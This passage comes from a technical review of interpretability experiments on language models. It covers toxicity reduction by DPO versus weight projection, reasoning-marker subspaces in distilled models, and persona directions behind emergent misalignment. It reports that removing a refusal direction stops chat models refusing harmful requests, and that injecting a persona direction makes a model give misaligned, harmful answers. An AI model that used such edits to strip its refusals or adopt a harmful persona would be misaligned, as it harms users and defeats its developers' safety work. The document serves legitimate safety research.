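Here m and v are the neuron's activation and output vector before training, and m' and v' are their values after training. A neuron is toxic if its output vector points toward u and anti-toxic if it points away. Its activation can be positive or negative, so there are four groups of neurons that can lower toxicity.

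| Output vector | Activation | Change that lowers toxicity | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Positive | Less positive | 31.8% |
| Anti-toxic | Negative | Less negative | 37.3% |
| Toxic | Negative | More negative | 30.9%, together with the row below |
| Anti-toxic | Positive | More positive | (included above) |

Zeroing can imitate only the changes in the first two rows, which shrink an activation toward zero. The other changes make neurons write more strongly away from the toxic direction.

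These percentages are shares of the 48.0 by which the neurons that lowered toxicity reduced writing along u. Other neurons increased it by 40.8, leaving a net reduction of 7.2. The toxic neurons in the first row contributed 31.8% of the 48.0, or about 15, which is about twice the net reduction. The other groups therefore didn't necessarily produce two-thirds of the net reduction.

The researchers also set neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO. Doing this for all four groups lowered toxicity to 0.114, below DPO's 0.208, because it left out the neurons that DPO had moved the wrong way.

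### The same test on larger models

The 2025 version of the study, retitled *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, adds three larger models, and toxic neurons account for 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. The earlier figure of 31.8% came from GPT-2 alone and included every neuron even slightly aligned with the toxic direction. The later figures cover a smaller set of neurons that promote toxic words.

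In all four models, the changes to 52% to 58% of neurons lowered toxicity, and the changes to the rest raised it. How much a neuron's activation changed was almost uncorrelated with how toxic its output vector was. DPO's effect on the toxic direction therefore came from a small imbalance among a very large number of changes.

Yang and colleagues then tried to produce such an imbalance without training. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, choosing each sign to reduce writing along the toxic direction. The toxicity scores in the table aren't comparable with those in the first version, where unedited GPT-2 scored 0.453.

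| Change | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Steering against the toxic direction | 0.310 | 0.335 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.221 |
| All four groups set to activations after DPO | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Signed 1% changes | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |

The signed changes matched or beat DPO in every model. They left perplexity almost unchanged, while DPO roughly doubled Llama's, from about 7 to 15. However, the signed changes lowered the score for how well the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals, from 0.225 to 0.196 in Llama.

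Steering achieved 55% to 94% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. As a control, Yang and colleagues copied over only the neurons that DPO had moved the wrong way, and toxicity rose in all four models. It rose most in GPT-2, to 0.853, but that model's perplexity also went above 400, so it was barely working.

Changing half of the neurons by 5% worked worse than changing 55% of them by 1% in all four models. This doesn't fit the explanation, because if toxicity depended only on the total amount written along u, the 5% change should have worked better.

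Labeling neurons as toxic or anti-toxic also depends on using a single direction. When the researchers used three directions for toxicity in GPT-2, 74.7% of neurons were toxic along at least one of them and anti-toxic along another, so those neurons had no single sign to correct.

### Projecting a toxic subspace out of the weights

Projection avoids this problem because it removes a component whatever its sign. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *DeTox*, applied it to the MLP output matrices in the later layers of five models. For each layer, their method has four steps:

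1. Run pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model, and subtract the non-toxic activations from the toxic ones. Each pair gives one difference vector t.
2. Remove from each t its component along the average non-toxic activation, which mostly represents common words and punctuation.
3. Use singular value decomposition to find the leading directions among the differences, two for GPT-2 and ten for the larger models.
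4. Project these directions out of the matrix.

They used 500 pairs for projection and 2,000 for DPO. Mistral-SFT is a version of Mistral-7B that has already had supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | Toxicity: original | DPO | Projection | Perplexity: original | DPO | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 48.0% | 36.4% | 26.8% | 29.7 | 29.9 | 32.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5% | 36.4% | 30.4% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
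| Mistral-SFT | 33.5% | 24.0% | 26.0% | 8.2 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| OPT-6.7B | 46.5% | 45.3% | 43.5% | 14.7 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| GPT-J-6B | 45.3% | 43.7% | 37.4% | 13.2 | 14.0 | 14.5 |

Projection reduced toxicity more than DPO did in four of the five models, though neither reduced it much in OPT. Mistral-7B's average accuracy on seven general tests fell from 64.2% to 63.6%. A later version of the study, which calls the method ProFS, reports the same toxicity for GPT-2 after projection.

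Uppaal and colleagues also tested the edit without its second step. GPT-2's toxicity fell to 9.9%, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense, so a low toxicity score alone doesn't show that an edit is good. The choice of layers also mattered. Editing layers 15 to 24 gave the best result, while editing layers 1 to 10 raised toxicity to 74.6%. The leading differences in early layers may represent something other than toxicity that the model needs to write normal text.

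One further test varied the number of pairs in the data, and another swapped the "toxic" and "non-toxic" labels on some of them.

| Pairs | Labels swapped | Toxicity after DPO | Toxicity after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | 47.4% | 30.6% |
| 500 | None | 37.6% | 26.8% |
| 1,000 | None | 37.6% | 26.6% |
| 500 | 20% | 44.6% | 26.7% |
| 500 | 50% | 51.4% | 28.2% |

Swapping the labels of a pair changes its difference vector from t to −t. Singular value decomposition finds the same directions either way, because they depend on the sum of t·tᵀ over all pairs, where the sign of t cancels. The small rise in toxicity from 26.8% to 28.2% may come from the second step, since swapped labels put some toxic sentences into the average. DPO depends on the signs, so when half of the labels were swapped, the pairs pushed the model in opposite directions, and it ended up slightly more toxic than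 the original model, which scored 48.0%.

Even swapping every label wouldn't make projection increase toxicity, whereas DPO would then train the model to prefer toxic answers.

The two methods still act on some of the same directions. Uppaal and colleagues found that far more of DPO's first gradient lay in the toxic subspace than of a random matrix, especially in later layers and with more data. They conclude that projection is like a single DPO step with the noise removed. But this comparison covers only the first step and leaves out the sign and size of the full update.

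The method may also work for other harms. On prompts from 19 categories, including cybercrime, violence and privacy violations, a language model acting as judge rated the edited Mistral-7B's responses above the original's 56% to 88% of the time.

### Whether the findings conflict

Yang and colleagues found that ablation falls well short of DPO, while Uppaal and colleagues found that projection usually does better than DPO. The results differ partly because Yang's team zeroed neurons, while Uppaal's team removed a direction. Suppose one toxic neuron writes 2 along the toxic direction and 100 other neurons write 0.03 each, for a total of 5. Zeroing the toxic neuron leaves 3, while projecting out the direction leaves 0. Training could lower the toxic neuron's contribution to 1.5 and lower each of the others by 0.05, which brings the total to −0.5. Yang and colleagues suggested removing the toxic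 direction from the MLP matrices as a next step.

In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) zeroed the 500 most toxic neurons, which lowered toxicity by only 0.08 in GPT-2 medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B. They attribute this to the remaining neurons, which can together produce the same toxic content. Some neurons they had classed as non-toxic promoted swear words when their activations were negative. Reversing activations so that neurons' outputs pointed away from the toxic direction brought Qwen3's toxicity close to zero, but the toxicity score doesn't measure whether the text still made sense.

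Duan and colleagues then collected toxic directions from all layers, kept those most closely tied to a list of offensive words, and projected the resulting subspace out of every MLP. In tests on six models, this lowered toxicity more than the method of Uppaal and colleagues, and both projection methods did substantially better than DPO with less data. Projection's advantage over DPO therefore doesn't depend on a single way of finding the subspace.

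DPO training was also stronger in some studies than in others. It cut GPT-2 medium's toxicity by 54% in Lee and colleagues' experiment and by 61% in the later version of Yang and colleagues' study, but by only 24% in Uppaal and colleagues' study, where projection cut it by 44%. For Mistral-7B, DPO cut toxicity by 56% in Yang and colleagues' study and by 14% in Uppaal and colleagues' study, where projection cut it by 28%. These percentages are only roughly comparable because the studies didn't all use the same scoring tool. Smaller training sets may explain some of the gap, although going from 500 to 1,000 pairs made no difference in GPT-2.

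Uppaal and colleagues also did not compare the methods at equal damage to the model. Projection raised GPT-2's perplexity by 9%, while their DPO raised it by less than 1%. Lee and colleagues' stronger DPO training raised perplexity by 8%, about as much as projection, and reduced toxicity more. Projection is clearly better when data are scarce or badly labeled, but these results don't show that it beats thorough preference training.

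DPO leaves the toxic neurons able to write toxic content if something activates them, whereas projection prevents the edited matrices from writing along the removed directions at all. Attention heads and unedited layers can still write along those directions.

Training can also aim at removal. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of pairs as DPO but trained the model to make its activations on toxic text indistinguishable from those on harmless text. It also trained the model to keep its predictions on harmless text close to the original model's. On toxic examples from the dataset used for training, GPT-2 small's toxicity was 0.096 with this method and 0.151 with DPO. The method made large changes concentrated in the toxic neurons, and its effect was more resistant to further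 fine-tuning meant to restore the toxicity, which in one test used only ten toxic examples.

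## Experiments that remove and add along the same directions

Removing a direction tests whether it is necessary for a behavior, and adding along it tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behavior in a model that did not show it before. Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on refusal. Removing the refusal direction stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

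Adding a direction can produce a behavior even when removing it doesn't stop that behavior, and the reverse can also happen. If either of two directions can trigger a behavior, removing just one may change nothing. If a model needs a direction for all fluent text, removing it stops every behavior, but adding more of it doesn't produce any particular behavior.

### Why each test needs a matched control

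Removing almost anything from a network does some damage, and a damaged model may stop showing the behavior for reasons unrelated to the chosen direction. A removal test therefore needs a control that deletes something else of the same size, but size can be measured in several ways, such as the number of directions or the amount of energy. Suppose an update's energy is spread evenly over 16 directions of a 1,024-dimensional output space, and an editor removes 8 of them, deleting half of the energy. A random 8-dimensional subspace has the same number of directions but holds only 8/1,024 of the energy, or 0.8%. Removing it would barely change the model, even if the behavior depended only on the total size of the update. A control matched on energy also deletes half of the update's energy, so it provides a much stricter test.

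Experiments that add a direction need a control because adding a large vector in any direction can make later layers unreliable, and the model may then give strange or harmful answers. The usual control is to add a random vector of the same length.

### A shared subspace in distilled models

Kim and colleagues ran both tests, removal and addition, on the updates of small models that had learned to reason by distillation, which means training on a larger model's written solutions. Reasoning models often use words such as "wait" and "recheck" in their long monologues, and the small models trained on this text learn to do the same. The experiments tested which part of a small model's update produces these words.

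Each teacher was a weighted average of two models, one that reasons at length and one that answers briefly. Kim and colleagues used three such pairs of models, with 1.5 billion (pair A), 4 billion (pair B) and 8 billion parameters (pair C). They mixed each pair in six proportions, from all reasoning model to all short-answer model. In every pair, the teachers abruptly stopped writing monologues once the short-answer model's share passed a certain point. Each pair taught three students with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, for a total of nine combinations. Every student learned through LoRA updates of rank 16, from math problems that its teachers solved correctly at all six proportions.

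The method for finding the shared subspace has four steps:

1. Take the updates of students whose teachers still wrote monologues.
2. For each matrix, find the 16 output directions of each update, and build the projector U·Uᵀ onto them.
3. Average these projectors. A direction inside every update's subspace gets an eigenvalue of 1. A direction that lies inside a third of them and is perpendicular to the others gets 1/3.
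4. Keep the directions with eigenvalues above 0.5 as the columns of V.

Unlike the multiplied projectors of Damirchi and colleagues, an average keeps a direction that most but not all of the updates share. The result had 5 to 8 directions per matrix, weighted by the size of each matrix's update, and held 47% to 72% of the update's energy.

### Removing the shared subspace

Kim and colleagues projected the subspace out of the updates of students taught by the pure reasoning model. For each edited student, they built V from other students' updates. They counted reflective markers such as "wait" in the edited student's answers to 200 competition math problems. The table shows the share of markers left after each edit, averaged over the three students in each pair.

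| What the edit removes from the update | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared subspace | 3.3% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Strongest directions outside it | 68% | 51% | 118% |
| Largest singular components | 28% | 6% | 11% |
| Random directions within the update | 29% | 4% | 24% |

The control in the second row removed only 46% to 98% as much energy as the main edit, so its result may not show that the shared subspace is special. The controls in the last two rows removed at least as much energy as the main edit. In pair A, they left almost nine times as many markers as the main edit did, so the choice of directions mattered. In pair B, random directions did nearly as well as the shared subspace.

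One reason is that these controls overlap with the edit they are meant to test. A rank-16 update has only 16 output directions, so a random selection that holds half the energy must include part of the shared subspace. The largest singular components lay mostly inside that subspace. Kim and colleagues therefore claim an effect beyond that of the largest components only for pair A and one student in pair C.

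Instead of deleting part of the update, they also shrank all of it by an amount matched to the energy of the shared subspace in LoRA's B factor. That left far more markers than the deletion did, so a smaller update doesn't explain the result by itself.

Averaged over all nine combinations, removal had these effects on the math problems:

| Student | Markers per 1,000 words | Tokens per answer | Accuracy |
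|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on long solutions | 22.0 | 4,820 | 13.9% |
| Same, with answers cut to the edited length | 15.0 | 1,076 | 16.0% |
| Shared subspace removed | 0.6 | 1,075 | 24.7% |
| Never trained on the solutions | 0.4 | 813 | 26.9% |

Cutting off the answers at the same length recovered little accuracy, so the edited students did write short, complete solutions. But they did no better than students that had never been trained on the long solutions. In pairs B and C, their accuracy was within 1.3 points of the untrained students'. Removal may have undone most of the training. If so, the test shows that the monologues depend on most of the update, not that a separate component produces them.

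The edit carried over to GSM8K, where removing the subspace found on competition math cut answer length from 3,596 to 353 tokens and raised accuracy from 34.2% to 47.6%.

### Grafting and amplifying it

To test sufficiency, Kim and colleagues took students of the pure short-answer teachers and added the shared part of the long-solution update:

ΔW' = ΔW_short + β·V·Vᵀ·ΔW_long

They tried β = 1, which adds the shared part at its original size, and β = 2, which doubles its size and quadruples its energy. They measured how far the graft closed the gap in markers between the two kinds of student, as a percentage. At 0%, the student has as few markers as it did before the graft, and at 100% it has as many as a student trained on long solutions.

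| Graft | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared part, β = 1 | 5% | 78% | 4% |
| Shared part, β = 2 | 106% | 148% | 162% |
| Whole long-solution update, at matched energy | 97% | 314% | 85% |

The two shared-part grafts have the same directions and sign but different sizes. In pairs A and C, the graft at its original size (β = 1) closed almost none of the gap, while the doubled graft (β = 2) closed more than all of it, so the effect was far from proportional to size. A researcher who tested only β = 1 would have concluded that the subspace was not sufficient. Because the experiment tested only two values of β, it can't show where between them the markers appear.

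Adding the whole update at the same energy worked about as well, so the graft doesn't show that the shared directions are better than the update's main directions in general. Adding directions from outside the shared subspace, as a control, had much less effect in most combinations.

The grafted students used the words but rarely completed an answer. At β = 2, the graft reduced the share of complete answers from 95% to 13.5% in pair A, from 83% to 0.1% in pair B, and from 89% to 0.1% in pair C, mostly because the students repeated themselves endlessly. Grafting other directions left most answers complete.

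Because of the repetition, Kim and colleagues decided after seeing the results to count markers only in the first 300 words. They had originally chosen to count them in whole answers. By that measure, the graft at β = 2 closed 27%, 84% and 132% of the gap, while the whole update closed 68%, 188% and 87%. The graft does not fully explain the low completion rates. Two of the three students in pair A finished about as rarely when they learned directly from long solutions, and one of the three student models had a tight limit on answer length.

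A third edit enlarged the shared part of the update by a factor of 1 + γ, then rescaled the whole update to its original norm, so that only the balance of directions changed. The shared part could grow only a little because it was already so large. If it holds half of the energy, it ends up at 1.26 times its original size with γ = 1 and 1.39 times with γ = 4, and it cannot exceed 1.41 times however large γ is. In the experiment, this limit was between 1.2 and 1.6, depending on the combination.

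Within that range, markers in the first 300 words changed by factors of 0.87 to 1.79. With γ = 4, markers in whole answers fell by 41% to 74% in five of the nine combinations and rose in only one. So shifting energy into the "thinking" directions did not reliably increase thinking, although removing them had almost stopped it.

### Removing and injecting a persona subspace

The grafts added directions to an update, but removing and adding directions can also be tested on activations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) applied both tests to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad financial advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. One explanation is that the training data change the kind of character the model plays. If so, the model may already have directions that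 represent such a character before fine-tuning.

Nadaf found them by having Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers under two system prompts, one describing the writer as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected only what the model had been told about the writer. Singular value decomposition of many such differences gave up to four directions at each of three middle layers. Subspaces computed in a similar way, but separately for medicine, finance, sports and code, had an average overlap of 0.513, on a scale where random subspaces score 0.0008 and identical ones score 1.

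Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on reckless financial advice while projecting the persona subspace out of the residual stream at those three layers. The projection was active only during training, so any difference at test time came from what the weights had learned. A second language model classified answers as misaligned if they were coherent but clearly harmful. It also judged how often the fine-tuned model gave reckless financial advice, as it had been trained to do.

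| Change during training | Misaligned answers | Reckless financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Persona subspace projected out of activations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random subspace of equal rank projected out | 27.5% | 89.4% |

The projection prevented all of the misalignment, but it also prevented the model from learning the task. Nadaf had required the task score to stay within 5 points of the ordinary model's, but it fell by 90. The two results aren't independent, because both scores come from the same judgment of how harmful an answer is. Reckless financial advice may also be just one expression of the character that the projection blocks. We can't tell from this experiment whether the projection removed only misalignment or the ability to play any bad character.

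The control has a weakness too, because it matches the number of directions but not how much the model uses them. Four random directions out of 5,120 hold about 0.08% of the squared length of a typical activation, and the persona directions held much more. Projecting out other heavily used directions might also have disrupted the training, but Nadaf did not test this.

To test sufficiency, Nadaf added the leading persona direction to the residual stream of the original model, which had no harmful fine-tuning. The dose is the length of the added vector divided by the length of a typical activation.

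| Dose | Misaligned, persona direction | Misaligned, random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 0.0% |

At the highest of these doses, the model gave more misaligned answers than the fine-tuned model, and 98% of its answers were still coherent. At a dose of 0.5, only 4.7% were coherent. This control is stronger than the one for removal, because the two vectors have exactly the same length and the random one had no effect at any dose in the table.

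Removal was less effective once the model had become misaligned. Projecting the subspace out of a published misaligned model while it generated answers lowered misalignment from 27.9% to 17.7%, while projecting out a random subspace gave 28.2%. The model may have needed these directions to learn the behavior but still be able to produce much of it without them. Or projection at three layers may be a weaker intervention after training than during it.

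### Projecting the gradient instead

Nadaf also tried to keep the persona subspace out of the weights. In this version the activations were free to move along it, but the filter

G_B' = (I − U·Uᵀ)·G_B

acted at every training step on G_B, the gradient for LoRA's B factor. U holds the persona directions of all three layers, at most 12 in total. Each column of B·A is a combination of the columns of B, so keeping B out of the subspace keeps the whole update out of it, whatever A does. These runs trained only the two kinds of matrix that write to the residual stream, so they have their own baseline.

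| Filter on the gradient | Misaligned answers | Reckless financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 80.1% |
| Persona directions removed | 26.6% | 81.9% |
| Only persona directions kept | 11.5% | 50.7% |

Removing the persona directions from the gradient had no effect, possibly because of the optimizer. Language models usually train with Adam or a close variant, which divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. This rescaling can reintroduce the directions that the projection removed.

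For example, suppose a model has two weights and the editor wants no change along u = (2, 1)/√5. The projected gradient is (1, −2), which is perpendicular to u. Adam's first step has the same size in every entry, so it is proportional to (1, −1). That vector has a component of 1/√5 along u, which accounts for 10% of its squared length. A plain gradient descent step would be proportional to (1, −2) and have no component along u.

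Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, measured this leakage. Their method limits forgetting during fine-tuning by keeping each update out of the leading singular directions of the original weights. In a small test, they protected 99% of the directions in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and trained it on eight examples for 60 steps. They compared different places to apply the projection:

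| Where the projection acts | Share of the final change in protected directions | Rise in loss on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 98% | 13.0 |
| Gradient, before Adam | 69% | 0.72 |
| Gradient and Adam's finished step | None | 3.28 |
| Adam's finished step only | None | 0.13 |

All four versions learned the eight examples equally well. Projecting only the gradient left most of the change in the directions it was meant to avoid, while projecting the finished step left none there.

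Nadaf's filter acted on the gradient before the optimizer, so it could leak in the same way, but how much depends on the number of protected directions. Like BitDelta, Adam's first step keeps only signs, so its cosine with a normally distributed gradient is again about 0.8. About 64% of the step's energy therefore stays along the gradient, and the other 36% scatters. Nearly all of the scattered energy lands in protected directions if they make up 99% of the total. If only 12 of 5,120 directions are protected and the scatter is even, those 12 receive 0.36 × 12/5,120, or less than 0.1%, of the step's energy.

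A related experiment supports this estimate. Nadaf applied the same filter to a different set of eight directions, computed from the updates of three misaligned models. The share of B's energy along these directions was 17.1% without the filter and 0.08% with it, about half of the 0.16% that eight random directions would hold. Nadaf gives no matching figure for the persona directions, but the filter, matrix types and training method were the same, so leakage is unlikely to explain the null result.

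Leakage could matter much more for the run that kept only the persona directions. That filter allowed at most 12 directions and blocked over 5,000, which is closer to what Chavan and colleagues tested. Some of the 11.5% misalignment may have come from changes outside the persona subspace, so the run is weak evidence that writing along those directions is sufficient.

A more likely reason for the null result is that an update can change activations along a direction without writing along it. If uᵀΔW = 0, the component of the new output along u is uᵀWx', where x' is the input after training has changed the earlier layers. Take the matrix W = [[3, 1], [0, 2]] from the worked example. If an earlier layer changes its input from (1, 1) to (2, 1), the component along u = (1, 0) rises from 4 to 7, although the top row of W has not changed. Projecting the activations removes this entire component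 at the chosen layers, while projecting the update only prevents ΔW from writing along u.

The filter's effect also depended on which directions it used. With the eight directions from the misaligned models' updates, it lowered the model's preference for misaligned answers by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for eight random directions. This preference is the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one, averaged over test questions. The share of misaligned answers fell from 22.6% to 20.9%. The filter also cut the model's preference for writing convincing villains and similar text on request from 9.3 to 3.5, whereas it was 9.6 with the random directions. The filter therefore reduced misalignment only slightly, while greatly reducing an ability the developer might want to keep.

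### Editing the weights after training

Nadaf then tried three edits to the weights after training, and none removed the misalignment. Nadaf evaluated all three with the same measure of preference for misaligned answers and did not test what the models wrote.

The first edit was meant to remove a misaligned disposition while keeping the harmless ability to portray a bad character. It started with a direction for misaligned assistants, subtracted the part that the model also uses for fictional villains, and projected the rest out of six matrices in the original model. The preference for misaligned answers fell by 0.23, but the ability to portray bad characters fell by 0.46.

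The second experiment used the formula (I − U·Uᵀ)ΔW to delete the persona component from the updates of three published misaligned models. Fine-tuning had raised each model's preference for misaligned answers by about 30, and the edit lowered it by only 0.03 to 0.15. The deleted part made up just 0.3% of the update by Frobenius norm, so removing it could undo little of the fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues almost stopped a behavior with the same formula, but they derived their subspace from the updates themselves, and it held around half of the updates' energy. Nadaf derived the subspace from activations, and very little of the updates lay in it.

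The third projected the persona directions out of six matrices in the original model and then injected the leading direction again. Misalignment began to rise at the same dose as in the unedited model and rose 1.21 times as steeply. Nadaf takes this as evidence that the edit suppresses the disposition without removing it. However, the injection adds the vector directly to the residual stream, after the edited matrices have written their output, so later layers could respond to it even if the edit to those matrices were perfect.

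Repeating the search for persona directions in the edited model gave better evidence that the edit had failed. About 97% of what the search found lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear. The edit had changed matrices in only three of the 48 layers, so the other layers could still write along the same directions.

The failures of the three edits are closely related because all three applied directions from the activations directly to the rows of the weight matrices. Nadaf did not try removing the eight directions that the misaligned models' updates actually used.

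### Directions that pass only one test

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, ran removal and addition tests on larger, 32-billion-parameter models from the same family. They first took a model made misaligned by full fine-tuning on bad medical advice and computed a direction from its misaligned answers. Projecting this direction out of the activations in the most effective group of layers lowered misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. Misalignment stayed near 22% when they instead removed a random direction or a persona direction taken from a model trained on insecure code. Removal can therefore require a direction computed from the model being edited rather than a similar one from another model.

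To test addition, they injected the insecure-code direction into models that had not learned from that data. On average, 2.83% of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random vector of equal length. On a separate set of questions, the rates were 6.3% with the insecure-code direction, 3.4% with the random vector, and 3.8% with no injection. The effect is real but small, and without the random control it would be hard to tell how much of the 2.83% came from simply disturbing the model.

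A third direction came from describing good and bad characters to the model, without any misaligned fine-tuning. Adding it to the ordinary instruction-tuned model raised misalignment to 11.5%, while adding the insecure-code direction at the same strength produced no misaligned answers out of 800. But removing the third direction from the medical model did not help: misalignment was 27.3% afterward, compared with 10.1% after removing the model's own direction in the same run. Adding the direction was therefore enough to cause misalignment in the instruction-tuned model, but there was no sign in this test that the medical model's misalignment depends on it. The removal may have been a poor test, though, because it worked best at the last layer, where it changed the output directly, and removing the direction from every layer made the text incoherent.

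An exploratory test on a smaller model trained to give bad medical advice found the opposite pattern. Removing one direction raised the number of safe answers from 1 to 6 out of 15. Adding it to the clean model lowered the number from 14 to 9, but adding a random direction of equal size lowered it to 12, so the evidence that the direction is enough to cause unsafe answers rests mostly on a difference of three answers.

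### Steering away from a direction during training

Nadaf prevented misalignment by projecting out the persona subspace during training, and reports that Drake and Eberstadt also reduced misalignment with this kind of projection, at two other model sizes. But when Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a fixed amount along the persona direction while training models on bad medical advice, misalignment increased.

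| Model | Ordinary training | Steering away during training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 24% | about 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | about 19% | about 28% |

These results come from three training runs at each size. Nadaf cites 51% for the smaller model, from a single run. Steering with random vectors of equal length left misalignment at or below its usual level, so the increase depended on the direction.

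This probably happens because training compensates for the subtraction. Suppose the model fits the training data best when the component along the persona direction is 3, and steering subtracts 2. Training can then raise the component the weights produce to 5, so that 3 remains after the subtraction. When steering stops after training, the component is 5 instead of the 3 it would have been without steering.

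Projection sets the component along the unwanted direction to zero whether the weights produce 3, 5 or −5, so producing a larger component doesn't improve the fit. Steering away subtracts a constant from the component, which leaves its derivative at 1, so the gradient can still push the weights toward the unwanted direction to compensate. Projection makes the derivative 0, which blocks that gradient at the layers where it is applied.

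By the same arithmetic, steering toward a bad trait during training might prevent the model from learning it. If steering supplies 2 of the 3, the weights need to supply only 1. Drake and Eberstadt describe earlier work on persona vectors that uses this method to keep models from acquiring unwanted traits. In their own experiments, steering toward the misaligned persona during training did not make the models misaligned, although adding the same direction at test time could.

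Edits with the same sign can therefore have opposite effects depending on when they are active. The weights can't adapt if a direction is subtracted after training, whereas subtracting it during training changes what the model learns. Drake and Eberstadt expect the outcome to depend on the training data too. They argue that blocking the persona works when the persona is a shortcut for learning a task that isn't openly harmful, such as writing insecure code, but can backfire when the training answers are openly harmful, such as bad medical advice.
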